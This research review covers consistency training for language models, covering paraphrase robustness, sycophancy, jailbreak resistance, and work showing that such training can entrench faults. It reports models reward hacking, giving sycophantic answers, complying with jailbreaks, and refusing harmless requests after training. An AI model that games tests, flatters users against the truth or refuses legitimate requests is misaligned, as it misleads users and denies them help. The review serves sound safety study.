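He measured the effect with XParaCon, short for cross-paraphrase consistency. Each question has three wordings, and the model answers each wording with the options in eight different orders. This gives three accuracies per question, whose standard deviation is σ. The score is the negative logarithm of the average σ over *n* questions:

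$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\right)$$

An increase of 1 means that the average standard deviation has halved.

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | XParaCon before | XParaCon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 2.19 | 2.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 1.92 | 2.32 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 2.66 | 2.85 |
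| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 2.73 | 2.62 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 2.85 | 2.92 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.49 | 4.86 |

Accuracy and consistency both rose in four of the six rows. Llama became more consistent in mathematics but lost five points of accuracy, which Choi calls a possible trade-off between consistency and correctness. Mistral became more accurate in mathematics but less consistent.

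Llama's gains in consistency are probably overstated. Choi kept a question for RoParQ only if Llama 3.1 8B, before fine-tuning, answered only one or two of its three wordings correctly in all eight orders. The benchmark therefore consists of questions on which that model was inconsistent. Almost any change to the model would move some of its inconsistencies to other questions, which the benchmark doesn't contain. This problem doesn't affect the other two models, whose gains are smaller.

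A model can also get a high XParaCon by being consistently wrong. If it gets every question wrong in every wording, its average σ is zero, so its score is infinite. Before fine-tuning, Mistral answered only a third of the mathematics questions correctly but had a much higher XParaCon than Llama, which answered nearly three quarters correctly.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, trained Vicuna and Llama 2 models from 2023 in two stages. They first fine-tuned each model on paraphrased instructions paired with the original correct responses. In the second stage, the model answered each task under ten paraphrased instructions and graded its own responses. A response got 0 if it was the wrong type of answer, 1 if it was the right type but incorrect, and 2 if it was correct. They then trained the model to make the higher-graded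 responses more likely.

The paper describes these grades as self-rewards that need no additional human guidance, but the grading prompt included the reference answer. The grades also don't compare responses with one another. The training rewards correctness under many wordings, and responses come to agree because correct ones tend to match.

| Vicuna 13B | Agreement across instructions | Word overlap with reference |
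|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.796 | 0.160 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.802 | 0.390 |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions | 0.827 | 0.401 |
| Both stages | 0.839 | 0.419 |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain in overlap, while the paraphrases and the second stage produced most of the gain in agreement. Overlap is only a rough guide to accuracy, so Zhao and colleagues also rated responses themselves in cases where the original and fully trained models differed. They judged 44% of the trained model's responses correct and 14% of the original's. The grader's quality also mattered. When the original Vicuna did the grading, final overlap was 0.388, lower than after the first stage.

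### Copying the answer to a clean prompt

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, is a kind of inconsistency in which a model changes a right answer because the user prefers a wrong one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats it this way and applies the same idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply.

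They tested two methods on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a clean prompt, such as a plain arithmetic question. The experimenters then fine-tune it to give the same answer *y* when the prompt also contains a misleading cue, such as "I like answer A". *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) writes the loss for a set of altered prompts *x* as

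$$L=-\sum_{x}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*. The other method, activation consistency training, compares the model's internal activations on the two prompts, over the text with which both prompts end, and penalises the squared distance.

Neither method rewards giving the same answer to every question, because the targets come from the model as it was before training and differ from question to question. Shafayat and colleagues' fixed labels provide the same safeguard.

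Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Irpan and colleagues also measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using questions without cues. Training on answers did not lower accuracy, and for two of the larger Gemma models accuracy rose by about two standard errors. But the sycophancy test used only wrong suggestions, so a model that learned to ignore all suggestions, including correct ones, would do well on it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to disregard too much.

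The drawback was easier to see for jailbreaks. Training on answers cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked harmful. Averaged over two jailbreak tests and two tests of harmless requests, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time after training on answers, and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. After training on activations, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time and the model answered 88.3% of the harmless requests.

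Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues warn that if it doesn't, training could make it consistently unsafe. For jailbreaks, they used only requests that the model had refused in their clean form. Filtering this way requires someone to recognise a good answer, which is easy when the request is for bomb-making instructions but not for the contested questions that Oesterheld has in mind.

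### Models that already misbehave

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults, then applied seven consistency training methods, which varied widely. One method picks the most probable of three responses, and another has the model revise its own draft.

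The faults were reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice), reliance on spurious cues in restaurant reviews, and sycophancy about arithmetic. The last two columns give the average percentage-point change in how often the model misbehaved.

| Fault | Training runs in which it became rarer | Training on activations | Training on answers |
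|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious cues | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training weakens faults that vary between responses and strengthens stable ones. The sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms.

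The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues' findings. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic. This is plausible in general but hard to reconcile with their own example, where the clean prompt is only a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no opinion to agree with. Reading a sample of the target answers would show whether the explanation is right.

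In a control experiment, Africa and Mani fine-tuned four of the models on their own most likely answers, without comparing or selecting answers. Reward hacking became rarer in 70% of these training runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with the consistency methods. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from training a model on its own output rather than from making it consistent. Sycophancy hardly changed in the control, so selecting or revising answers probably caused the increase seen with the consistency methods. Choosing answers with a separate reward model also increased sycophancy, which suggests that selection can have this effect even when it isn't based on consistency.

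Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base Llama 3.1 models, but left it almost unchanged in the versions that Meta had already trained to follow instructions.
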